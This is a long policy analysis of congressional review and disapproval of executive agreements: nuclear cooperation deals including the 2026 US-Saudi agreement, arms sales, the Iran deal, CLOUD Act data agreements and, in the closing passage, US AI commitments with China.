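The Reagan administration signed a nuclear agreement with China in July 1985. It provided for exchanges of information and visits to check on American exports, but made no firm promise of IAEA inspections. Many members of Congress also suspected China of helping Pakistan build a bomb. In December, Congress passed a joint resolution that approved the agreement but banned exports under it until the President certified, among other things, that the checks would be effective in limiting American supplies to peaceful uses and that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons in ways that American law penalized.

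Reagan did not need this resolution, since the agreement could have taken effect without any vote. He could have vetoed the resolution and waited for the review period to end. He signed it anyway, probably because he preferred accepting the conditions to a longer dispute with Congress.

The agreement entered into force that month, but neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress added more conditions in a law authorizing the State Department's budget. China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that lacked IAEA safeguards, and in 1997 not to start new nuclear projects with Iran. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and exports became possible that March, more than twelve years after Congress approved the agreement. China had its own reasons to change its policy,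 including its wish for better relations with the United States. But Congress had given American officials a specific demand to make and allowed them to withhold nuclear exports until China met it.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would open only some of its reactors to inspectors, so an agreement with India could not meet the criterion on safeguarding all peaceful nuclear activities. In 2006 the George W. Bush administration proposed a law that would have waived this requirement for India and still let the agreement take effect unless Congress disapproved it. Congress granted the waiver but required that it vote to approve the agreement before it took effect. Congress could impose this condition because Bush needed a new law in any case.

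Bush submitted the text of the nuclear agreement with India on September 10, 2008, and both houses had approved it by October 1, the House by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. The approving law barred export licenses until India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA was in force and India had declared which sites the safeguards covered. Members were under pressure to accept the text as it stood. Some thought it was unclear what would happen if India tested another bomb, but the Senate rejected an amendment on this point and Congress didn't send the negotiators back.

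### Russia, the UAE and the effect of a pending review

Bush withdrew the Russian agreement in September 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia, while Congress was still reviewing it. He could instead have let the review finish and then declined to bring the agreement into force, so the review alone did not stop the agreement. But many members of Congress already objected to Russia's nuclear help for Iran, and the war made a vote against the agreement more likely.

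The withdrawal also meant that the next President had to start again. When President Obama resubmitted the agreement in May 2010, he told Congress that the situation in Georgia need no longer be an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating on Iran. The agreement took effect in January 2011 without a vote in either house.

The United Arab Emirates announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The Bush administration signed an agreement with it in January 2009, days before leaving office. The Obama administration renegotiated the text and in May sent Congress a version that made the pledge binding. The firmer text was easier to defend to members of Congress who worried about sensitive goods reaching Iran through Dubai. Congress let the agreement take effect that December.

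It is unclear how much credit Congress deserves for the resulting "gold standard". The UAE made the pledge before Congress received any text, but it presumably knew that an agreement would have to pass congressional review.

The UAE also protected itself against a neighbor getting a better deal. In a minute to the agreement, the United States promised the UAE terms "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other countries in the Middle East (Congressional Research Service, 2020). If the United States gives one of them better terms, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. This matters now because Saudi Arabia has negotiated an agreement without the gold standard.

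### A restriction that a report could lift

American and Saudi officials had discussed nuclear cooperation since 2009. According to Just Security, the talks repeatedly failed, partly because the two sides could not agree on enrichment or on the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. In July 2018 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a nonbinding resolution, described in Arms Control Today's *Senators Want Limits in Saudi Nuclear Accord*, that called for any Saudi agreement to ban enrichment and require the protocol.

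Congress went further in its annual military policy law for fiscal year 2020, the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1264 bars the President from sending Congress a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement for a country that has not implemented an Additional Protocol. The review can't begin without that assessment, so the restriction looks strong.

But the President can lift it by sending the relevant committees a report on the agreement's security benefits and waiting 90 days. Congress doesn't vote on the report, and the section sets no standard of evidence for it.

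President Trump sent such a report around November 24, 2025, a week after he and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced that negotiations were complete. The Arms Control Association obtained the report and analyzed it in *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (February 2026). The report listed enrichment among the "potential" areas of cooperation, but included no explicit statement that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium. It promised a special safeguards agreement between the two governments in place of the Additional Protocol.

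Representative Brad Sherman, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had not properly notified his party. According to Jewish Insider's *Brad Sherman pushes for restrictions on potential Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), he said no Democrat on the committee knew of the report before February. The 90-day waiting period ended around February 22. If Sherman is right, most of it had passed before the members most likely to object learned that it had started.

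The restriction forced the administration to put its reasons in writing nine months before it submitted the agreement, but it did not make Saudi Arabia accept the protocol. The public saw those reasons only because a private group obtained the report.

### What the two governments signed

On July 16, 2026, Trump made the required determination that the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement would not pose an unreasonable risk. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on July 20 and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on July 22. The law entitles two committees to be kept fully informed during such talks, but Zengerle writes that the announcement surprised members of Congress.

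The administration submitted the agreement on August 24. AGSI gives the date as July 24, which seems to be a mistake, because Trump sent his letter to the Speaker of the House on August 24. i24NEWS's *'The Kingdom strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons,'* summarizes that letter. The agreement lasts 30 years, though either side can end it with a year's notice. It allows exports of reactors, components and uranium, which must be low-enriched except in small samples. It also allows transfers of sensitive nuclear technology for a joint study of enrichment, or for other purposes if both governments agree in writing.

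The two-year study will examine whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense. If it would, one option is for the United States to build and run a plant there without giving Saudi officials direct access to the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study finds that it would not, Saudi Arabia could still pursue enrichment after ten years, alone or with another country. According to Davenport, the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a 123 agreement.

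*Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, says the plant could enrich uranium to just under 20 percent. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The limit worries specialists because most of the work of reaching bomb grade is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent.

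None of this automatically requires a vote of approval by Congress, because the nine criteria include neither a ban on enrichment nor an Additional Protocol. The administration submitted the agreement as an ordinary one.

### What Congress could not see or discuss in public

The administration sent Congress the agreement, the special safeguards agreement, the proliferation assessment and two confidential letters. The main text is public, but the letters remain classified, so members can read them but can't quote them in debate or ask outside experts about them.

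That is a problem because the letters may change the meaning of the public text. Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia will choose from an agreed list of suppliers. But according to the Arms Control Association, press reports on one of the letters suggest that Saudi Arabia can hire foreign companies if they offer better terms. One of the administration's main arguments is that the agreement will bring business to American companies, but the public cannot check whether the letter weakens that argument.

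Sherman raised a more basic objection after reading the public and classified portions of the agreement. He said in *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal Opening the Door* (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, 2026) that the classified portion contained a blank page labeled "to be filled in later". He concluded that the administration had not met the Atomic Energy Act's requirement to submit the whole agreement.

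If Sherman is right, the review period arguably never started. But the act provides no way for a member to have a submission declared incomplete, and neither the administration nor the Republican leaders of Congress had any reason to agree with him. It is unclear whether the blank page belonged to the agreement or to an accompanying document. Opponents acted as though the review was under way, including Sherman, who called for a resolution of disapproval in the same statement.

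Public hearings might have brought out some of these points, but the two committees had held none by November 30. Menton (2026) raised similar concerns in a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, which urged Congress to ask hard questions about the agreement's unusual features.

### A condition outside the text

Soon after the signing, Trump wrote on social media that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognized Israel. The text contains no such condition, and Trump submitted it to Congress unchanged. But in August an administration official told The National (2026) that the agreement "will only move forward" if Saudi Arabia joins. Saudi officials have avoided contradicting this.

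Trump can enforce the condition himself. Once the review ends, he may bring the agreement into force but doesn't have to, so he can hold it back indefinitely. For the same reason, he can drop the condition at any time without asking Congress.

The demand may also have made opposition seem less urgent. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in July that he was not comfortable with the agreement, but "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." A senator who believes this has little reason to vote against a President of the same party. But the review could end before Saudi Arabia decides, and Kennedy would then miss his chance to vote under the special procedures.

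### The arguments over the agreement

The administration argues that Saudi Arabia will build nuclear plants with somebody's help, and that the United States should provide it. It told Congress in a report that cooperation would keep rival powers from gaining influence there for decades, revive the American nuclear industry and make Saudi Arabia's program more transparent. The agreement calls for Westinghouse AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the agreement as the legal basis for a decades-long partnership.

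Officials also say the risk of a weapons program is under control. In his letter, Trump notes that Saudi Arabia belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to an administration memo described in WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, the agreement covers only peaceful cooperation, and the United States does not support a Saudi weapons program. According to the November report, the United States would transfer no nuclear material or equipment until the special safeguards agreement was in force.

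Critics focus on the crown prince's statement that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear weapon if Iran did. They also say that the special safeguards agreement is a poor substitute for the Additional Protocol, which 144 countries had in place by 2025. The Arms Control Association compares the two roughly as follows:

| What inspectors may need to check | Additional Protocol | Special US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
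|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites without American involvement | Wider access across the country's program | No added access |
| Sites the government has not declared | Access to investigate evidence of secret work | No assured access |
| Centrifuge research that uses no uranium | Access | No access |
| Uranium mines and mills | Access | No access |
| Traces of nuclear material over a wide area | Environmental sampling possible | No such sampling |

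Standard IAEA safeguards would still apply at declared sites with nuclear material. The gaps matter most if Saudi Arabia runs a second program without American help, because inspectors would have fewer ways to detect it.

Other objections concern other countries in the region. Sherman warned that Egypt and Turkey might want similar programs, and the UAE could now ask to drop its own pledge. Senator John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, said the agreement could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment. Iran has long argued that other countries should not single it out for restrictions.

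The disagreement depends largely on what Saudi Arabia would do without this agreement. If it would buy reactors and enrichment technology from a less demanding supplier, a plant run by Americans may be safer. If few suppliers would sell it that technology, the United States is giving up a restriction that was working. The administration has not shown publicly that another supplier was ready to provide enrichment, and the reported ten-year provision weakens its case because Saudi Arabia could eventually turn to another supplier anyway. But the critics can't show that continuing to hold out for the gold standard would have worked, since doing so had failed for more than fifteen years.

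Some specialists want a middle course between approval and rejection. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, took this position in an October Brookings analysis, *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks*. In September, 24 nonproliferation experts asked Congress to "oppose or condition" the agreement. The Senate cannot amend a resolution under Section 130's special procedures, so Congress can attach conditions only through an ordinary law, as it did for China in 1985.

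### The resolutions of disapproval

On September 17, House Democrats announced a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). They were in the minority, and House procedure gave them no way to force a vote.

Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced a joint resolution of disapproval in the Senate on October 15. Their announcement, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026), said that the Senate could vote after November 29, 45 days later, when the Foreign Relations Committee would lose control of the resolution. The special procedures therefore worked as Congress intended in one respect, because two senators from the minority could get a vote on an agreement that the President and the majority leadership did not want to debate.

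On December 1 Merkley and Markey said they expected the vote late that week or early the next. News organizations had reported no result by December 5. Zengerle considered the resolution unlikely to win majorities in both houses, which Republicans control until January. Even if the Senate passed it, House leaders could decline to schedule a vote, and Trump could veto it if it passed both houses.

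Some Republicans had demanded strict terms before the text arrived. James Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that the gold standard "has to be included". As a senator, Marco Rubio had campaigned for the same terms and for a required vote on any Saudi agreement. As Secretary of State, he became responsible for the assessment that Congress received in August.

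Merkley and Markey said they also wanted to put members on record. A recorded vote could matter even if the resolution fails. If a large minority that includes Republicans votes for it, Saudi Arabia will have reason to expect trouble from later Congresses, and American officials will have a better argument for strict terms when the two governments discuss enrichment.

### What the next Congress could do

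AGSI expects the agreement to enter into force in December, before Democrats take control of both houses. If the review is still unfinished when the old Congress adjourns for good, the count of review days will restart in January and opponents will get another chance to block the agreement under the special procedures. If the review is complete, they will need to pass an ordinary bill, which Republicans can filibuster and Trump can veto.

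Trump's condition could still help opponents of the agreement. If he is waiting for Saudi Arabia to recognize Israel, the review may have ended without the United States being bound. Congress could then pass restrictions without breaking a promise to Saudi Arabia. Opponents would find it no easier to get the votes, but they would not face the argument that the United States must honor an agreement already in force.

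Even after the agreement enters into force, Congress would have time to act before the most sensitive decisions. The safeguards agreement has to take effect before exports begin, and the enrichment study will take two years. Congress could hold the hearings it has not held and demand the missing page. It could also try to restrict enrichment transfers through a spending or defense bill that Trump wants for other reasons. It used such bills to add conditions on trade with China in 1990 and to create the Additional Protocol restriction in 2019.

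Experience with that restriction suggests that the wording would matter a great deal. A rule that the President can waive by sending a report would probably achieve little. A rule that no enrichment technology may go to Saudi Arabia until Congress approves the transfer would be much stronger, but would also give Trump more reason to veto the bill containing it.

### Markey's bill and the default rule

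Markey had tried to change the procedure before the agreement was signed. His bill, S. 4243, would "require a joint resolution of approval" before a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia could take effect. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *S 4243* (2026), he introduced it on March 26, 2026, and the Senate sent it the same day to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it has remained.

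Sherman announced a similar bill in the House in February. He had first introduced it in 2018 with Rubio, then a senator, according to his office's *Congressman Brad Sherman Sounds Alarm on Potential Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

Under Markey's bill, the Saudi agreement would need the kind of vote that Congress required for India. Members would have the same text and information as they have now, but Trump would have to find a majority in each house. Republicans with doubts, such as Kennedy and Barrasso, could not let the agreement take effect by doing nothing. Their leaders would have to schedule a vote, and might have to ask the administration for better terms to win it. Opponents could stop the agreement by winning in either house, whereas now they must win in both and then overcome a veto.

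If a vote were required, Saudi Arabia might refuse to make concessions for an agreement that Congress could reject, or might turn to another supplier while Congress delayed. The bill limits these risks by applying to one country, so routine renewals with countries such as Norway would continue under the ordinary procedure. But singling out Saudi Arabia might offend its government. Existing law offers a more neutral approach, since it requires a vote whenever an agreement departs from one of the nine criteria. Congress could add the Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment to those criteria. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill along these lines in 2011, but it never became law.

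Markey's bill also faces the problem it is meant to solve, because Trump can veto any bill that requires an approving vote. Bush accepted a required vote on India because he could not complete his agreement without new legislation. Under the existing procedure, the Saudi agreement could take effect without a vote, so Trump had no reason to sign a bill requiring one.

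## Can Congress stop an agreement by disapproving it?

Because the President can veto a resolution of disapproval, Congress needs far more votes to disapprove an agreement than to withhold approval from one.

### Counting the votes

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. The House does not vote on treaties.

Later approval needs a majority in each house, so 51 senators or 218 representatives can defeat the agreement. If the Senate splits 50 to 50, the Vice President decides. Where the filibuster applies, 41 senators can defeat it.

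To pass a resolution of disapproval, opponents need a majority in both houses. The President, who has usually just negotiated the agreement, can then veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the agreement survives if either 34 senators or 146 representatives side with the President.

| Procedure | Votes that stop the agreement | Votes that save it |
|---|---|---|
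| Treaty | 34 senators | 67 senators |
| Later approval, no filibuster | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and the Vice President, plus 218 representatives |
| Later approval, with filibuster | 41 senators or 218 representatives | 60 senators and 218 representatives |
| Disapproval, if the President vetoes it | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |

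Thirty-four senators can therefore defeat a treaty that everyone else in the Senate supports, or save an agreement that everyone else in Congress opposes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, but they would still need 11 Republicans to override a veto.

Repealing the statute that authorized an agreement is no easier, because the same 34 senators can sustain a veto of the repeal. Congress can grant the power by simple majorities if the President signs the bill, but needs two-thirds of each house to take it back if the President objects. Its best chance is to put the repeal in a defense or spending bill that the President wants to sign, or to wait for a President who doesn't want the power.

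These thresholds fall when members are absent, because an override needs two-thirds of those who vote. Congress has still rarely come close to meeting them.

### Fifty years of arms sales

Congress has tried to disapprove arms sales much more often than international agreements. A sale is a contract with a foreign government or an export license for an American company, but Congress reviews it in much the same way as a nuclear agreement.

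The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes the procedure. The President must notify Congress 30 calendar days before concluding a large sale, or 15 days before for NATO countries and five other close partners. For most buyers, a sale of major military equipment counts as large at $14 million. The notice period keeps running during recesses, unlike the one for nuclear agreements. After ten days, a senator can move to take a resolution of disapproval out of committee, and the Senate can then debate it for no more than ten hours. House members have no similar way to do this.

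From 1974, Congress could block an arms sale by concurrent resolution. After *INS v. Chadha* ended legislative vetoes, Congress amended the law in 1986 to require a joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions introduced up to March 2022. No concurrent resolution passed both houses. Six joint resolutions did, and Presidents vetoed five.

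| Year | Subject | Vote on passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Arms for Jordan | Senate 97–1, House by voice | Reagan signed it |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Senate 73–22, House by voice | Veto; Senate override failed 66–34 |
| 1989 | Joint fighter project with Japan | Senate by voice, House 241–168 | Veto; Senate override failed 66–34 |
| 2019 | Three resolutions on arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Senate 53–45 on two and 51–45 on one; House 238–190 on two and 237–190 on one | Vetoes; Senate overrides failed 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 |

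The 1985 resolution led Reagan to postpone the arms sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. The Congressional Research Service doesn't count this delay as blocking the sale, and concluded in March 2026 that no resolution of disapproval had ever blocked an arms sale.

Congress came closest in 1986. Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile. The House voted 356 to 62 for its own version of a resolution to block the sale, far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Reagan vetoed the resolution Congress passed but told the Senate majority leader the same day that he would drop the Stingers. Two weeks later, the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead.

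In 1989 the Senate also fell one vote short of overriding the veto of the resolution on the Japanese fighter. But the House had passed that resolution with only 59 percent of the vote, so an override would probably have failed there.

In May 2019 Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in the first Trump administration, used an exception in the law. He declared an emergency, which let 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan go ahead without the waiting period. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them, which Trump vetoed. Each override attempt won a majority in the Senate but fell at least ten votes short of two-thirds. The House majorities were more than 50 votes short of the 290 that a full House would have needed to override a veto.

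Most resolutions failed long before they could reach a President. In 2017 the Senate voted 53 to 47 against taking a resolution on Saudi Arabia out of committee, and in 2022 it rejected a similar motion on Egypt 80 to 19. These votes suggest that a majority supported, or at least accepted, many sales, though some members may not have bothered to oppose a sale because they expected a veto.

The total of 274 resolutions also overstates how often Congress seriously tried to stop a sale. Senators introduced about 60 of them on a single day in September 1976 and another 22 on June 5, 2019. The list includes one 1989 resolution on Pakistan twice.

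### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program. The Obama administration regarded the deal as a nonbinding political commitment that needed no approval from Congress. Statutes imposed many of the American sanctions but let the President waive them.

Congress had prepared for this in May by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. President Obama had threatened to veto an earlier version, but accepted the bill after negotiators changed it and it gained wide support in both parties.

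The act applied to any nuclear agreement with Iran, whether or not it was legally binding. Obama had five days to send Congress the text, its annexes and related documents. Congress then had 30 days to review them, or 60 if they arrived between July 10 and September 7, when members would be away for much of the time. Obama could not lift the statutory sanctions during the review. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, he had to wait another 12 days while he decided whether to veto it, and 10 more if he did. He could lift the sanctions if Congress did nothing, but not if the resolution became law.

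Obama submitted the deal on July 19, so the review ran until September 17. By September 2, 34 senators had said they would support the deal, enough to sustain a veto.

Obama never had to veto the resolution of disapproval. The act had no expedited procedures for it, so supporters of the deal could filibuster. On September 10, a motion to end debate got 58 votes, from all 54 Republicans and four Democrats, but it needed 60. Two more attempts failed over the following week. Under the arms sales procedure, those 58 senators could have passed the resolution and forced Obama to veto it, though they still would not have had the votes to override him.

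House Republican leaders held a vote on approving the deal instead. On September 11 the House voted 269 to 162 against approval, with 25 Democrats opposed. The vote had no legal effect because the deal didn't need approval.

The House also voted 245 to 186 that Obama had not complied with the act, because he had not submitted two separate arrangements between Iran and the IAEA. Its Republican majority argued that the review period had therefore never started. Obama went ahead with the agreement anyway. Sherman made a similar argument about the Saudi nuclear agreement in 2026, and had no better way to enforce it.

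If members had voted the same way under a procedure that required approval, the deal would have failed. Fifty-eight senators opposed it, and 34 can defeat a treaty. Both houses also had majorities against approval. But members might have voted differently if the deal had depended on their votes. Some could oppose it freely because they knew it would survive, and Obama would have had to offer more to doubtful Democrats.

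Critics of the act say it reversed the constitutional rule for treaties by letting a deal proceed with the support of only a third of one house. Its defenders reply that the realistic alternative was no vote at all, since Obama could already waive the sanctions and claimed he could make the deal alone. Compared with that alternative, Congress gained the text, hearings and a two-month delay, but it did not gain the power to reject the deal.

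The deal's narrow support also made it less durable. The act required the President to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. When Trump refused to do so in October 2017, Congress had 60 days to restore the sanctions under expedited procedures but did not. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 without a vote in Congress.

### Data agreements under the CLOUD Act

Congress has also used disapproval for the newer problem of how police in one country get electronic evidence from companies in another. Before 2018, American law generally barred companies such as Google from giving the contents of a customer's messages directly to a foreign government. A British detective who wanted a suspect's emails had to go through the Justice Department, which could take months or even years.

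The *CLOUD Act* (2018) lets the executive branch remove this bar for a country by concluding an agreement with it. Congress passed the act at the end of a 2,232-page spending bill. Senator Ron Wyden objected in a statement from his office, *Wyden Warns Against Allowing Foreign Access to Americans’ Data*, that a President could make such deals with "nearly zero congressional involvement".

Congress did set detailed criteria, however. The Attorney General, with the agreement of the Secretary of State, must certify that:

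- the other country's laws give robust protection to privacy and civil liberties
- its government has procedures to limit what it collects, keeps and shares about Americans
- the agreement does not require companies to be able to decrypt data
- the agreement limits the orders that the other government can send

Under those limits, the foreign government cannot target Americans or anyone in the United States. Each order must concern a serious crime and name a specific person, account or device, and a judge or other independent authority must oversee it.

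The Attorney General has to explain each finding to Congress, but no court can review the certification. If members think the other country's laws fall short, they have to stop the agreement themselves.

Members of Congress have 180 days to disapprove a data agreement, starting when the Attorney General notifies four committees. That is twice as long as for a nuclear agreement. But only the majority and minority leaders can introduce a resolution of disapproval, or, in the Senate, another senator they choose. Senators Merkley and Markey could introduce their own resolution against the Saudi nuclear agreement, but their party leader would have to choose them to introduce one against a data agreement.

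The committees can hold a resolution for 120 days, so if leaders introduce one after day 60, it may stay in committee until the review ends. Once a resolution leaves committee, the Senate rules are much like those for nuclear agreements, and the House rules are stronger. If the Senate passes a resolution, the House committees get only seven more days, and members can then force a vote on whether to take it up. House leaders therefore can't block the resolution by doing nothing, as they can with one on a nuclear agreement, but the President can still veto it.

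The United States and Britain signed the first agreement on October 3, 2019. Later that month Human Rights Watch (2019) and other rights groups urged Congress to oppose it. The Justice Department sent the agreement to Congress in December but did not notify the committees until January 10, 2020, because of what it called a clerical error. That moved the end of the review to July 8, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Congress did not disapprove the agreement, and it took effect in October 2022. The second agreement, and the only other one so far, took effect in January 2024, after the Justice Department signed it with Australia in December 2021.

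Lawfare reports that Britain had sent American companies 20,142 requests under its agreement by October 2024, almost all of them for wiretaps. The United States had sent British companies 63, according to a witness at a June 2025 House Judiciary Committee hearing, *Foreign Influence on American’s Data Through the CLOUD Act* (2025). Some imbalance was predictable because so many large internet companies are American.

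### Renewal without a vote

The Attorney General's certification lasts five years. To renew it, the Attorney General sends the committees a report on the reasons, any changes in the other country's laws and any problems that have come up. Renewal has no waiting period and no special procedure for disapproval. A change to the agreement's text starts a new 90-day review, but a change in how the other government behaves does not.

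This became important soon after the Justice Department renewed the British certification in November 2024. The department reported that British law provided "robust substantive and procedural protections for privacy and civil liberties" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In January 2025, according to news reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of backups stored on its servers by customers around the world, including Americans.

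The act's rule on decryption did not prevent this, because the rule covers only the terms of the agreement, and Britain had used its own surveillance law. But the agreement made such an order more useful to Britain. Once Apple could read the backups, Britain could ask the company for them directly, as Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International told the committee.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the Attorney General to reexamine the finding on British privacy protections. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) demanded the department's records on the renewal. Representative Andy Biggs, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, wanted the administration to use the agreement's 30-day termination clause to force Britain to renegotiate.

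The administration could have ignored all of this, but it did press Britain. In a July letter, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) credited Trump and Vice President Vance with encouraging the British government to scale back its demands. Congress had no part in that decision and still struggles to find out what is happening. In a September letter to the British tribunal that hears surveillance complaints, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) reported that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President about a surveillance dispute but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

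In February 2025, Wyden released a draft bill, the *Global Trust in American Online Services Act*, that would require Congress to approve each data agreement, each change to one and each five-year renewal. Approval would take a majority of all members of each house, not just of those voting. Existing agreements would end after a year unless Congress renewed them.

This could have made a difference in the dispute over Apple. If the bill had already been law, the Attorney General would have had to ask Congress to renew the British agreement in late 2024, and leaders would have had 180 days to introduce a resolution of approval. News of the order broke in February, well within that time, so members could have refused to renew the agreement until Britain backed down.

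Other proposals would change the criteria but not who approves the agreement. Richard Salgado, a former Google lawyer, told the House committee that a country should not qualify if it forces American companies to weaken their security, and Gregory Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar proposal. Stricter criteria would help even if Congress never voted, but the Attorney General would still decide whether a country met them, and no court could review that decision.

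Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, supports a ban on using these agreements to enforce foreign decryption orders, but she also thinks the United States has concluded too few agreements. Talks with the European Union and Canada had stalled when she wrote in March, though Wyden said in July that Canada was negotiating. She wants Congress to encourage new agreements, but requiring a vote on each one would probably make them harder to conclude. With fewer agreements, more countries will rely on the slow process the act was meant to replace, or try to pressure companies directly.

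### Influence before the vote

As with nuclear agreements, Congress may have more power than its failed resolutions suggest, because Presidents sometimes change a deal before any vote. The best evidence of this influence comes from arms sales.

The executive branch has given the two foreign affairs committees informal notice of major sales since 1976. Under **tiered review**, which the State Department introduced in 2012, this notice comes 20 to 40 days before the formal one. Members can ask questions in confidence, which avoids embarrassing the buyer. They can also place a **hold** on a sale, and the department generally does not send the formal notification while a member's serious concerns are unresolved.

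In practice, a single well-placed member can sometimes use a hold to delay a sale that 66 senators could not stop by a formal vote. But a hold is only a custom, and the Congressional Research Service quotes the State Department's inspector general as saying that the department "is not precluded from proceeding" despite one.

Presidents have changed several sales under pressure. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 for a resolution to block the sale of radar surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Reagan made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate then rejected the resolution by 52 to 48. Congress could still block a sale by concurrent resolution at the time, so Reagan would have lost if three senators had changed sides. Congress later required him to certify, before delivering the aircraft, that the commitments had been met.

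A sale of F-16 fighters to Pakistan collapsed in 2016 even though the Senate had voted 71 to 24 against taking up a resolution to stop it. Members of Congress objected to using American military aid to help buy the aircraft, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired that May. Congress influenced the sale mainly through its control of money rather than its power to disapprove the sale.

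In these examples, Presidents gave way when opposition was very broad or when they needed something from Congress. Reagan delayed the sale to Jordan after a 97 to 1 vote and dropped the Stingers when opponents were close to a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolutions in 2019, when opponents had only a narrow majority, and the sales continued.

That pattern rests on a few cases, which the Congressional Research Service chose as examples and not as a representative sample. Holds are usually confidential, and the report gives no count of the holds members have placed or of the sales that changed as a result. Even a visible concession can be hard to interpret, because officials who expect resistance may ask for more than they need and then give some of it up. Reagan may therefore have conceded less than it seemed when he dropped the Stingers.

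Presidents can also avoid the process by declaring an emergency. The Biden administration did this for sales to Ukraine and Israel. In March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio did it for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait.

This influence may also be weaker for international agreements. Arms sales come up often, so a State Department that ignores a hold will soon need the same committee's cooperation on another sale. A data agreement with one country may come up only once in several years, and the CLOUD Act does not require the Justice Department to consult Congress during the talks. In his July letter, Wyden urged the administration to make Canada promise not to force American companies to help spy on Americans. If officials ignore him, the agreement can still take effect unless opponents have the votes to override a veto.

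## Did Congress have a say in the AI commitments made so far?

Under review and disapproval, the executive branch must at least send Congress a text and wait. The main AI commitments that the United States made to other governments in 2025 and 2026 went through no such procedure, and Congress did not vote on any of them.

| Commitment | Form | Authority the executive branch can rely on | Role of Congress |
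|---|---|---|---|
| AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Partnerships between governments, tied to deals by American companies | The President's power over diplomacy, and export control law for the chips | No vote on the partnerships; Congress passed the export control law in 2018 |
| AI dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | Separate announcements by the two governments | The President's power over diplomacy | No vote; a report to Congress if the commitments qualify under the Case Act |
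| Understanding with China on human control of military AI, November 2026 | Public only through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account | The President's power over diplomacy and command of the armed forces | No vote; unclear whether the law requires a report |

### The dialogue and incident channel with China

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments announced new channels for consultation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how useful these channels would be. In July, Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue, and Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier AI to be near the top of the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September.

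US and Chinese economic officials did much of the preparation. They met in New York before the summit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

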